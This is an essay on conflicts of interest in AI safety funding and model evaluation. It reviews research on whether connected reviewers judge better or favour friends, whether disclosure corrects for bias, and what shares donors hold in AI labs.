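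Accountants check figures against established standards, and a company that distrusts one large firm can hire another. AI evaluators are still working out how to measure risks, and few people know enough about frontier models to do it. If funders applied auditors' rules on friendship to everyone who works at Constellation, the remaining evaluators might be impartial but unable to tell when a lab had designed a test badly. METR itself resisted the comparison with auditors some time before Amodei's proposal, when it stated that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude.

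### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

Some evaluators accept payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as part of building an industry modelled on larger, established ones. A fee can meet the forum's conditions if it does not depend on the findings, and it would make an evaluator less dependent on a few rich donors. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still knows that the lab can hire a more lenient evaluator next year.

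An evaluator funded by donations does not rely on the lab for payment, but the lab still controls its access. The evaluator also depends on donors who may have their own ties to the labs. METR's government income, including a contract with the European AI Office, avoids the influence of both paying labs and private donors, though METR describes that contract as a small part of its income.

Other proposals would put an intermediary between the company and the evaluator. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested that frontier labs pool their money in a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bringing the founding members together and providing the first money. An evaluator that angered one lab would then be less likely to lose income. But the labs would still be paying as a group, and they might share an interest in avoiding harsh evaluators, so the evaluators'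 independence would depend largely on who ran the fund.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that companies now either test their own systems or choose the firms that do. If an evaluator had close friends at a lab, this body could send a second evaluator from a different social circle. It would need the power to require access to do this reliably, because a company that can turn evaluators away still has a say in who examines it.

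## Do connected reviewers judge better or favour their friends?

Replacing a reviewer who is the applicant's friend with one from another social circle improves a decision only if the friend's favouritism did more harm than their knowledge did good. The earlier worked example showed that either effect could be larger, but its figures were invented. Economists have estimated both effects in medical research grants, academic promotions and bank lending, where they could follow thousands of decisions and see how the successful applicants later performed.

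Economists can't distinguish favouritism from better judgement by comparing success rates alone. Applicants who know a reviewer may do better because the reviewer favours them, because the reviewer can vouch for them with more confidence, or because good researchers know more people. But favouritism helps strong and weak applicants alike, whereas better information helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, because a reviewer who knows the work well also knows its flaws. To separate these effects, economists need a measure of applicants' quality and some randomness in who gets a connected reviewer.

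### Medical research grants

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant, which committees of scientists reviewed between 1992 and 2005. She counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH rules already kept co-authors, advisers and colleagues out of the decision, so her results are about reviewers who work on similar problems, and apply only indirectly to friends.

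Li compared applicants cited by permanent committee members with applicants cited by temporary ones. She could not just compare cited applicants with uncited ones, because scientists whom many reviewers cite are usually better scientists. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 13 temporary ones. The two groups had similar publication records, and many people served in both roles at different times. But permanent members had more influence, partly because each usually gave the first assessment of eight to ten applications, while a temporary member handled one or two. So if one applicant has been cited by a single permanent member and another by a single temporary member, the two should be about equally good on average, but the first has a more powerful connection.

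Li also needed to measure the quality of the rejected proposals. Applicants for these grants often submitted research that was nearly finished, and many published it even if the NIH turned them down. She counted citations up to 2008 for papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, which was too soon for the grant to have paid for the work. Among applications with similar scores, funded ones did no better on this measure than unfunded ones, so the grants probably weren't inflating it.

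An additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 21.4%. Li attributed about 0.5 points to bias, because applicants gained that much whatever the quality of their proposals. They would have needed to improve their proposals by about a quarter of a standard deviation to gain as much on merit. But committees also judged these applicants more accurately. The same improvement in quality raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants connected to a permanent member and by 0.67 points for the others.

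Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated connected applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the NIH would have funded 4.5% fewer connected applicants. The funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer citations, and the number of high-impact papers would have fallen by about as much. High-impact papers are the closest thing in her data to the rare successes that hits-based funders want, so this result gives Karnofsky's argument some support. The difference is small, though, and in the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li describes the benefits of expertise as only "weakly" greater than the harm from bias.

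In Li's model, a committee may do better by listening to a reviewer it knows is biased. Suppose it should fund any proposal worth more than 60 points, and a reviewer gets a private benefit worth 5 points when his own field wins a grant. He will recommend anything in his field that he expects to be worth more than 55. The committee will fund a few proposals it should have rejected, but that is a small loss if he is unusually good at recognising proposals worth 90. If his private benefit were 40 points, he would recommend almost everything in his field, and the committee would do better to ignore him.

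Connections explained only a little of the variation between committees. After Li allowed for the applicant's past record, improving a proposal's quality by one standard deviation raised its chance of funding by about 6.3% at the median committee. Ignoring connections would have cut this to 4.7%. But in the worst quarter to third of committees, better proposals were less likely to get funded, perhaps because those committees prioritised something else, such as supporting new researchers. An applicant could therefore lose far more from an unlucky choice of committee than from having no connection to its members.

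Her estimate covers only submitted applications, so it misses people who never applied and any effort that applicants held back. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li warned that a researcher who expects bias against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she said that a student from a minority or a rural institution might not enter a "clubby" field at all.

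Reviewers can be harsher on work in their own field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. They may have noticed more flaws, or held familiar work to a higher standard. In a narrow field, an applicant could therefore do worse with an expert than with an outsider, even if the expert has nothing against her.

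### Academic promotions in Spain

The NIH's rules prevented Li from studying close personal ties, but hardly anyone followed Spain's rules on such ties. From 2002 to 2006, Spanish academics who wanted to become associate or full professors had to pass a national exam in their discipline. Officials chose each seven-member jury by drawing numbered balls from a drum. Jurors were supposed to step aside if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate, but only 22 of the 832 professors drawn to judge their own PhD students stepped aside.

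*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) used the lottery that selects jurors to measure the effect of ties in 967 exams with more than 31,000 applications. Suppose two candidates each have a former adviser among the eligible professors, but only one of the advisers is drawn for the jury. Over enough such cases, any difference in success between candidates whose adviser was drawn and those whose adviser was not must come from having the adviser on the jury, because nothing else separates the two groups.

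On average, about 11% of candidates succeeded. The table shows the effect of having one more connected juror. A weak tie means that the juror and candidate had met through a PhD examination, for example because the juror had examined the candidate's thesis or the two had examined someone else's together.

| Juror's tie to the candidate | Rise in chance of promotion | Rise relative to average | Later research, compared with others promoted |
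|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 9 points | 78% | Weaker |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 points | 35% | Weaker |
| Weak tie | 2 points | 19% | Stronger |
| Indirect tie, such as a shared co-author | No clear effect | – | Not the main comparison |

The last column covers the five years after the exam. Candidates who had their adviser, a co-author or a colleague on the jury had weaker research records than other successful candidates both before and after promotion, so the jurors do not seem to have spotted hidden talent. Candidates promoted with a weak tie later did better than the rest. The difference was only marginally significant overall, but it was large for new associate professors, about a quarter of a standard deviation for each additional weak tie. These candidates had shorter records, so a juror who had read a candidate's thesis closely had more to add.

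Having an adviser or co-author on the jury helped a candidate about as much as being one standard deviation better on four measures at once: publications, citations, students supervised and PhD juries served on. Candidates with stronger records gained more from their ties than weaker ones did. Favouritism towards strong candidates is also the hardest kind to catch with a spot check like the 50/40/10 rule.

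Distinguished jurors overrated candidates they were connected to about as much as other jurors did. This is a problem for a funder that hopes to avoid favouritism by choosing people with excellent judgment, since someone can be very good at research and still be unfair to strangers. In smaller disciplines, candidates had more ties to their jurors, and having an adviser or co-author on the jury helped them more.

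Publications don't capture everything a university wants. An adviser may know that a candidate teaches well or is generous with colleagues, and an outsider who only counts papers would mistake a sensible choice for favouritism. Zinovyeva and Bagues accepted this possibility but doubted that it could explain such large effects. In the published version (2015), they concluded that bias outweighed information for advisers, co-authors and colleagues, and that weaker ties "may improve" selection.

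In *Promotion through Connections*, Bramoullé and a co-author reanalysed the same data with a method that does not depend on what candidates did later, since a promotion can itself change how much someone publishes. If jurors know only that several candidates have identical published records, they should treat them much the same. A connected juror may also know that one candidate has an excellent unfinished paper and another has run out of ideas, so decisions about connected candidates should look more random to someone who sees only the published record. Favouritism would instead raise the chances of all connected candidates. The reanalysis found signs of both better information and favouritism, broadly in line with the evidence from later publications.

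The Spanish evidence against close ties is therefore stronger than the NIH evidence for them. Li found a small net benefit from reviewers whom the NIH had already screened for personal relationships. In Spain, where jurors judged their own students and co-authors, the favouritism was several times larger, and there was no sign that it led to better research.

### Hometowns and grant panels in China

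Some ties, such as a shared hometown, give a reviewer almost no professional information about a candidate. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2018) studied elections to the Chinese academies of sciences and engineering, two of the country's highest honours for researchers. Candidates from the same hometown as a member of the selection committee were 39% more likely to win, which looks much more like favouritism than expertise.

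The whole advantage arose at the stage that included an in-person meeting. Kudo (2018), in *科学の世界の「えこひいき」*, a commentary on the research, explains that each academic section has a standing committee of about twenty members. All the section's members vote in the final election, but committee members are well placed to influence them. Elected candidates with a hometown tie were half as likely as other new members to have a high-impact publication. Having a new member was also associated with about $9.5 million more in annual funding for the member's institution.

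*Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022) studies a case closer to AI safety grantmaking. The National Natural Science Foundation of China first sends applications to outside experts, then has panels of 13 to 20 people choose among those that pass. It picks the panellists only days before they meet and months after the application deadline, so researchers can't time their applications to get a friendly panel. Hu and Huang matched the names of about 9,000 panellists to more than 230,000 grants.

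Institutions that had a panellist at some point won an average of about 3.5 grants a year in a given field and grant type. Having someone on the relevant panel added about 4.5. Most of this advantage disappeared in years when the same person was not on the panel, so it cannot have come only from the institution's general strength. Hu and Huang also found that people who had shared at least two earlier grants with a panellist won about 18% more grants when that panellist served, compared with 8% more for those who had shared only one.

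Connected grant winners published about as many papers as unconnected ones but were first author on fewer of them, and the papers they led received 15% fewer citations after the award. Hu and Huang concluded that favouritism was probably the main explanation. However, they had data only on successful applications, so they could not check, as Li did, whether panellists were also better at rejecting weak proposals from people they knew.

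Favouritism may also help some friends more than others. Bao and Huang (2024), in *Gender-specific favoritism in science*, found that sharing a hometown, college or employer with a recruiter could help men more than women in elections to the Chinese academies. In Spain, women also gained less than men from having an adviser or co-author on the jury, and they had fewer ties to jurors. Female applicants could therefore remain at a disadvantage even if a funder hired more women as reviewers or encouraged more women to apply.

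Shared hometowns do not always help in China. Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite*, found that sharing a hometown or college with a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, reduced a candidate's chance of joining it by 5 to 9 percentage points. The penalty was much larger when the connected member was junior, which suggests that members may have seen people from their own circle as rivals. AI safety researchers also compete for grants and jobs, so a reviewer who knows an applicant through a competing project may be too harsh, and a funder that asks only about friendships would miss that conflict.

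### Why banks and lenders' friends sometimes do well

Loans are easier to score than research, because the borrower either repays or doesn't. In *Friends with money*, Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2012) examined loans in which managers at the bank and the borrowing company had previously attended college or worked together. The connected companies paid much lower interest, as if their credit rating had risen by a step. In an earlier draft, Engelberg and colleagues (2010) reported that these companies also got larger loans with fewer restrictive conditions.

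The connected borrowers' credit ratings and share prices tended to improve after the loan, which would be surprising if bankers had been favouring friends by lending cheaply to bad companies. Engelberg and colleagues thought the bankers either knew more about these companies or found it easier to monitor them. AI safety funders could also benefit from easier monitoring, since a grantee may admit to a friend that a project has stalled months before telling a stranger.

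But bankers might form relationships mainly with promising companies. To address this, Herpfer (2016) studied what happened when bankers left their jobs, which ended relationships for reasons that often had little to do with the borrower. He too found that stronger personal relationships led to lower interest rates, and concluded that the lower rates reflected the bankers' better information rather than nepotism.

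Lending inside an elite service club in Germany turned out much worse. Its members included bankers and the heads of companies, and loans between members made up about 5% of all bank lending. The bankers kept lending to members' companies that were performing badly, when the money would have done more good elsewhere. State-owned banks did this the most. The bankers did not offer fellow members noticeably cheaper loans.

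The two results can be reconciled because they largely concern different decisions. The American evidence is mainly about loan terms and how companies performed afterwards, while the German banks kept lending when they should have stopped. A tie can give a banker the knowledge to judge whether a friend's company is promising, but it also makes him less willing to hurt the friend by cutting off a company that is failing.

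Bank ownership probably matters too. If a private bank lends to too many of its managers' friends, its shareholders lose money and have reason to replace the managers. A state-owned bank can pass the loss on to taxpayers, who may never hear about it. Large American borrowers also have credit ratings, and several banks often share a loan to them, so other people with money at stake can question a friendly banker's opinion.

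### Which of these conditions hold in AI safety

A tie seems most useful when it gives the reviewer close knowledge of the work without much loyalty to the person. An AI safety funder can find such reviewers among people who have refereed an applicant's paper, supervised a short project or argued with her at a workshop. Housemates, romantic partners and close friends seem less suitable. None of these studies measured the effect of living with an applicant, but the Spanish results get steadily worse as ties get closer, and that pattern is unlikely to reverse for people who live together.

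Mentors are a harder case. Evan Hubinger mentored researchers and then funded them through Manifund. The Spanish thesis advisers knew their students at least as well as he knew those researchers, yet the candidates they helped to promote did worse than others. Hubinger's mentees had much shorter records than candidates for a professorship, so his private knowledge of them was probably more useful. That is a reason to have a mentor describe a junior researcher's work in detail, but a much weaker reason to let the mentor decide alone.

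Favouritism can persist even when results are easy to check. Anyone could look up a Spanish professor's publications, and jurors still promoted their weaker students, presumably because they faced no consequences for it. To prevent favouritism, someone has to notice the poor results and then trust the reviewer less. AI safety funders have trouble noticing poor results because they can rarely tell which grants reduced the risk. A committee in Li's model needs some idea of how biased its adviser is before it can decide whether to listen, and a funder cannot easily learn this from outcomes that may take decades to appear.

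Technical research, such as work on detecting deception in AI models, can produce experiments that a stranger can repeat, so it resembles the work in Li's study fairly closely. A reviewer can much more easily mistake liking the founder for believing in the project when the grant is for political advocacy or for a new group that promises to think about the long-term future. A funder should therefore be more willing to rely on a connected reviewer for technical research than for these other grants, even though it may feel a greater need for personal trust when there is less to check.

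Few AI safety grantmakers bear losses as a private bank's owners do. Moskovitz and Tallinn fund much of the field with their own money and presumably want it to achieve something, but their advisers are spending someone else's money. An adviser whose recommendations fail could lose influence or a job, but only if the donor can tell that they failed. An adviser who rejects a close friend's proposal faces the friend's disappointment that same week.

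Grant renewals deserve particular suspicion. A Coefficient Giving investigator who stays in touch with a grantee should notice trouble early, as the American bankers may have done. But when a project ought to end, she is in the same position as the German club members, and may have a friendship to protect and her own earlier judgment to defend. A colleague with no tie to the grantee would know less about it but could examine the past grant, which makes an outsider's job easier than it was when the grantee first applied.

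Funders' use of conversations adds to the risk of favouritism. Most AI safety grants involve them from the start, and in China the hometown advantage came entirely from the stage with a meeting. A confident friend of the applicant can sway people in a meeting who would have rated the written proposal differently. This isn't a reason to avoid conversations, since they can also bring out knowledge that an application leaves out. AI safety is also much smaller than most academic disciplines, and in Spain ties were more common and had more influence in small disciplines.

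The public grant data cannot show how large these effects are in AI safety, because they omit rejected applicants and mostly do not record who already knew whom. Researchers would also need a measure of quality, and citations would be a poor one because some of the field's most valuable work may be unpublished advice to a government or a lab.

Even so, the evidence from elsewhere supports keeping reviewers who know an applicant's work mainly through professional contact, especially when the work is technical and the applicant has a short record. It also supports not letting close friends, partners and long-term mentors make the decision, especially when the project is hard to score and the question is whether to keep funding it.

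## Does disclosure correct for bias?

People who want funders to publish ties usually assume that readers will discount a connected person's recommendation by about the right amount, and that grantmakers will be more careful if they know their ties are public. Researchers have tested both assumptions in experiments on advice, and have studied what happened after US law required drug companies to publish their payments to doctors. Some of these studies involved friends, but none involved grantmakers.

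### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were advisers, who examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The rest were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion. An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess off by more than $5.

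The experimenters paid one group of advisers on the same scale as the estimators, so that both wanted an accurate guess. They paid the other advisers more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. For about half of these conflicted advisers, they disclosed the incentive to the estimator in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

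| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers suggested values about $3.30 above their own private estimates when the estimator did not know about the conflict, and about $7.10 above when the estimator did. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Psychologists call the second effect moral licensing.

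The estimators became more sceptical after a disclosure, but not by enough. The advice rose by $4, while the gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50. Estimators also could not know how much to subtract, so their guesses seem to have varied more. The average guess was almost equal to the average true value, but this was partly luck, because the students tended to underestimate the value of the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth, and the estimators earned less.

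The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant. The fall in estimators' pay was just short of significance, and the rise in their average guess could easily have been due to chance.

In a second experiment, with 261 people, Cain replaced the jars with local houses, which participants could value more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds and had a sheet of facts about each house. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, but conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, and discounting tended to make their estimates more accurate.

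Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined the two explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. FORRT's record of attempts to repeat that work, which has the same title, lists one successful replication, published by Sunita Sah in 2019. She again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no evidence that it made recipients' estimates less accurate. When she pooled her results with the original ones, however, recipients had earned less with disclosure.

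Moral licensing itself is in more doubt. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failures to reproduce a well-known result, in which people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. The largest attempt had 940 participants. These failures weaken moral licensing as an explanation for the advisers' behaviour, but the advisers could still have exaggerated for tactical reasons.

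### Why people follow advice they distrust

Telling people that advice may be poor has only a small effect on how much they use it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets. On average, people moved their estimates 37% of the way towards the advice when they had no particular information about the adviser, and 32% when the adviser's description suggested low quality.

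Suppose a donor thinks a project deserves 50 points out of 100 and a fund manager gives it 80. Without a warning, the donor moves 37% of the way toward the manager's rating and ends at about 61. With a warning, she moves 32% of the way and ends just below 60. But if the manager expects this discount and raises his rating to 90, she ends at about 63, higher than if he had disclosed nothing. These figures are only illustrative, because a warning about a conflict of interest may have more effect than describing the advice as low quality.

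Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments. In the first, 120 "choosers" each picked one of two dice rolls with different prizes. Nearly everyone in a trial run preferred roll A. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took roll B, and most of them recommended it. Among the choosers they advised to take B, 53% did so when the adviser didn't disclose this incentive, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. The choosers who knew about the incentive trusted the advice less, but they reported wanting to help the adviser and feeling uncomfortable about refusing. With more valuable prizes, 36% followed the advice without disclosure and 82% with it.

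Sah and colleagues found several ways to reduce this pressure:

- **Someone else discloses the conflict.** When choosers learned of it from the experimenters' written instructions, 52% followed the bad advice, compared with 84% when the adviser told them.
- **The adviser does not know that the chooser knows.** In a later experiment, compliance was 92% after a personal disclosure, 72% when the experimenters disclosed the conflict and the adviser knew they had, and 47% when the adviser didn't know.
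- **The chooser can reconsider alone.** After a personal disclosure, 88% took roll B in front of the adviser, but only 50% stuck with it once the adviser had left.

Deciding in private did not completely remove the problem. Among choosers who decided alone from the start, 59% followed the bad advice after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one.

*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) identified another source of pressure. People worry that rejecting advice just after hearing about a conflict will look like accusing the adviser of bias. This happened with both financial and non-financial conflicts. In one experiment, a man on a ferry paid passengers $5 for answering a survey and let them exchange the money for a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% took it. When he also said he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did.

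Even without the pressure, people may not use the information. In a randomised trial, the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, posted letters to patients about their doctors' financial links to industry, leaving them plenty of time to think before their appointments. Many patients remembered the letters, but those who were sent them trusted their doctors no less and missed no more appointments than other patients did. They may have preferred not to worry because finding another doctor is a lot of trouble for someone who is ill.

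Readers can also become too distrustful after a disclosure. Chicago Booth describes a survey in which about 1,500 Americans read summaries of research. Their trust in the findings fell by about a third when they learned that the researchers had a possible conflict of interest. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) found in six experiments with 1,766 people that disclosure lowered trust even when the advice was good and honest.

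In the earlier example, a reviewer added one point to every friend's rating, which cut the expected quality of her grants from 1.57 to 1.44. A colleague who knew the exact size of the bonus could subtract it and bring expected quality back to 1.57. But if he subtracted two points, her friends' ratings would be one point too low, and expected quality would again be 1.44.

### When advisers can avoid the conflict

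None of these advisers could avoid their conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first confirmed that disclosure could backfire in that situation, using a task in which recipients estimated the number of dots in a grid. They then let 101 new advisers choose between being paid $5 if the recipient's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

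When advisers knew that the recipient would not learn of their choice, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, their advice was on average 8 dots too high and 35% of recipients gave an accurate estimate, compared with 62 dots and 14% without it. In a further experiment with 248 advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16% with it. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, probably because the experimenters told recipients when an adviser had chosen to stay silent.

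Disclosure seems to work better when it changes what advisers do before they give advice than when it relies on readers to correct the advice afterwards. An investigator might pass an application to a colleague because the funder will publish her tie to the applicant, but only if she knows this before she takes the case.

Doctors can refuse a drug company's hospitality, so their behaviour offers a test of disclosure outside the laboratory. Since 2013, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act has required companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared four large companies' payments in states that were new to disclosure with their payments in neighbouring Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had their own disclosure laws. In the newly covered states,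 the number of doctors who accepted meals fell by nearly 900 a year relative to each of these two states. The main analysis found no significant change in payments for travel, although some later checks found that fewer doctors received them.

Nationally, doctors who took meals from these companies received about $80 worth a year on average, and those who took travel received about $1,800. The law seems to have had its clearest effect on meals, the smaller benefit and the easiest for doctors to give up.

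Prescribing changed very little when the Sunshine Act's disclosure rules expanded in 2021 to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the generic share of these clinicians' prescriptions rose by only 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors'. Generics already made up about 85% of the total, which left limited room for an increase.

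Earlier state laws had mixed results. *From symbolism to substance* cites research that found negligible effects on brand-name prescribing in Maine and West Virginia, and other research in which gift bans achieved more than disclosure alone. A recusal rule is a funder's closest equivalent to a gift ban. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 review, also describes as mixed the evidence on whether the national database has changed payments.

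### When the tie is a friendship

An estimator who learned that the adviser earned more for high guesses at least knew that the advice was likely to be too high. A friendship is harder to interpret because, unlike a payment, it can bring better information as well as favouritism, and a reader who sees only "close friend" can't tell which effect is larger. *Insinuation Anxiety* notes that disclosure has sometimes increased trust in an adviser, and a donor could reasonably see a professional tie as a sign of expertise.

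A grantmaker can sell shares or refuse a fee, but she should not have to give up a friend to do her job. She can leave the decision to someone else instead. Cain warns that people may also go out of their way to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's draft, for example, a manager could have kept her time with a friend just below four hours a month, or remembered spending less time than she did.

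In *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014) asked company directors how far they would cut research spending in a hypothetical case where a cut would help the chief executive earn a bonus. According to Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial*, 6% of directors who were not friends with the chief executive were willing to cut at least $10 million, compared with 28% of friends whose friendship was private and 62% of friends whose friendship was public. In a second experiment, shareholders were more likely to agree with the directors' cuts when they knew about the friendship.

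*Director friendships with the CEO* (Norman, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that nonprofit directors who had never served on a company's board were less willing to manipulate earnings for a chief executive who was a friend than for one who was not. Disclosure did not make them more willing. Nonprofit directors who had also served on company boards behaved like the study's company directors. Grantmakers at a charity may be more like the directors without company experience, but supporting a friend's grant proposal is much easier to defend in good conscience than manipulating accounts.

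That difference matters because most favouritism between friends is probably sincere. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An investigator who believes that her friend's project is excellent is not lying, and her colleagues may find her conviction persuasive.

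### What colleagues and donors can do with a disclosure

The estimators in the jar experiment could only guess how much to discount the advice, because they could not send someone else to examine the jar. An approver at a funder can ask someone else to evaluate the grant, but most donors cannot.

| Who learns of the tie | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Order a second review, reassign the case or refuse the grant | Have someone without a tie assess the renewal |
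| Large donor with access to staff | Ask questions or pay for a separate evaluation | Reduce or redirect future funding |
| Small donor to a pooled fund | Usually nothing | Give less, or give elsewhere |
| Outside researcher | Usually nothing | Compare ties and results across many grants |

Internal disclosure is therefore more useful for correcting a particular decision, provided the approver acts on it. In the earlier worked example, adding an independent second reviewer raised the expected quality of grants from 1.17 to 1.40. An approver who only resolves to be sceptical is in much the same position as the estimators.

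How the approver learns about the tie probably matters too. Coefficient Giving's investigators must tell the other approvers about a conflict themselves, which is the form of disclosure that created the most pressure in the dice experiments. Participants in those experiments were strangers who would never meet again, whereas an approver has to keep working with the investigator and may hesitate to order a second review that looks like an accusation. The legal team could tell the approver instead, and the approver could decide without the investigator present. Automatically requiring a second review for every close friendship would work even better, because it would not imply distrust of anyone.

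A small donor who reads a public disclosure at home feels less of this pressure, but has very little control over individual grants. Suppose she gives $500 a year to a fund that made fifty grants, five to managers' friends. She can't withhold her money from those five without also withdrawing it from the other forty-five. She could move to another fund if one suited her. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but AI safety donors have few funds to choose from and rarely learn which grants worked.

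Public disclosure is also useful in ways that do not depend on each donor correctly discounting for bias. It may lead grantmakers to step aside from cases they would rather not explain. It also lets outsiders look for patterns, as Issa Rice did with Open Philanthropy's grants before the funder generally stopped publishing ties. A list of relationships is less useful for this if it omits what the funder did about them. Even a note that the applicant's friend did not vote would be more informative if it added that a reviewer with no tie to the applicant had independently recommended the grant, because donors would then have a reason other than the friend's judgment to trust the decision.

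## Do a funder's shares in an AI company affect its grants?

If a grant investigator is friends with an applicant, the funder can give the case to a colleague, but reassigning the case doesn't help when the donor has the conflict. Two of the main donors to AI safety were early investors in frontier labs, and much of the money that may soon reach the field will come from people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Critics fear that funders will avoid grants that could hurt these companies.

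### What the donors own

Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. A spokesman for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna told The New York Times that the two moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it (report excerpted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, and the newspaper valued the stake only at "billions of dollars". Outsiders therefore cannot tell who votes the shares, whether the nonprofit has sold any, or whether it pays for AI safety grants.

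Bass gave more exact figures on social media in September 2026, writing that Good Ventures held the shares, that their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* also says the stake was reportedly worth $500 million and that it went to Moskovitz's charity. The tax returns summarised in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* cannot confirm any of this, because the latest covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer.

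The $7.7 billion looks like an extrapolation. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Multiplying $500 million by the ratio of those valuations gives about $7.8 billion. But this overstates the growth of an old stake, because Anthropic issued new shares in between, and $65 billion of the later valuation was money investors had just put in.

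The claim about the portfolio is also doubtful. Good Ventures had total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024. If it had received $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and its other assets had stayed the same, the stock would have made up about 49% of the total, which is still a very large holding in one company. Foundations must list their investments in their tax returns, so a later return could show whether Good Ventures holds the shares. However, a stake held through an investment fund might appear only under the fund's name.

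Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million from him and other investors. Tallinn has said that he invested in AI companies partly to keep in touch with them and argue for safety from the inside, and partly to displace investors who cared less about safety. He has also worried publicly that backing another AI developer might add to the race among them.

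### The money from Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That implies each founder held about $20 billion of shares, up from an estimated $14 billion a month earlier.

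| Source of money | Approximate size | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion pledged | Each founder |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, or $75 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's employees | Unknown | Each employee |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | The foundation's board |

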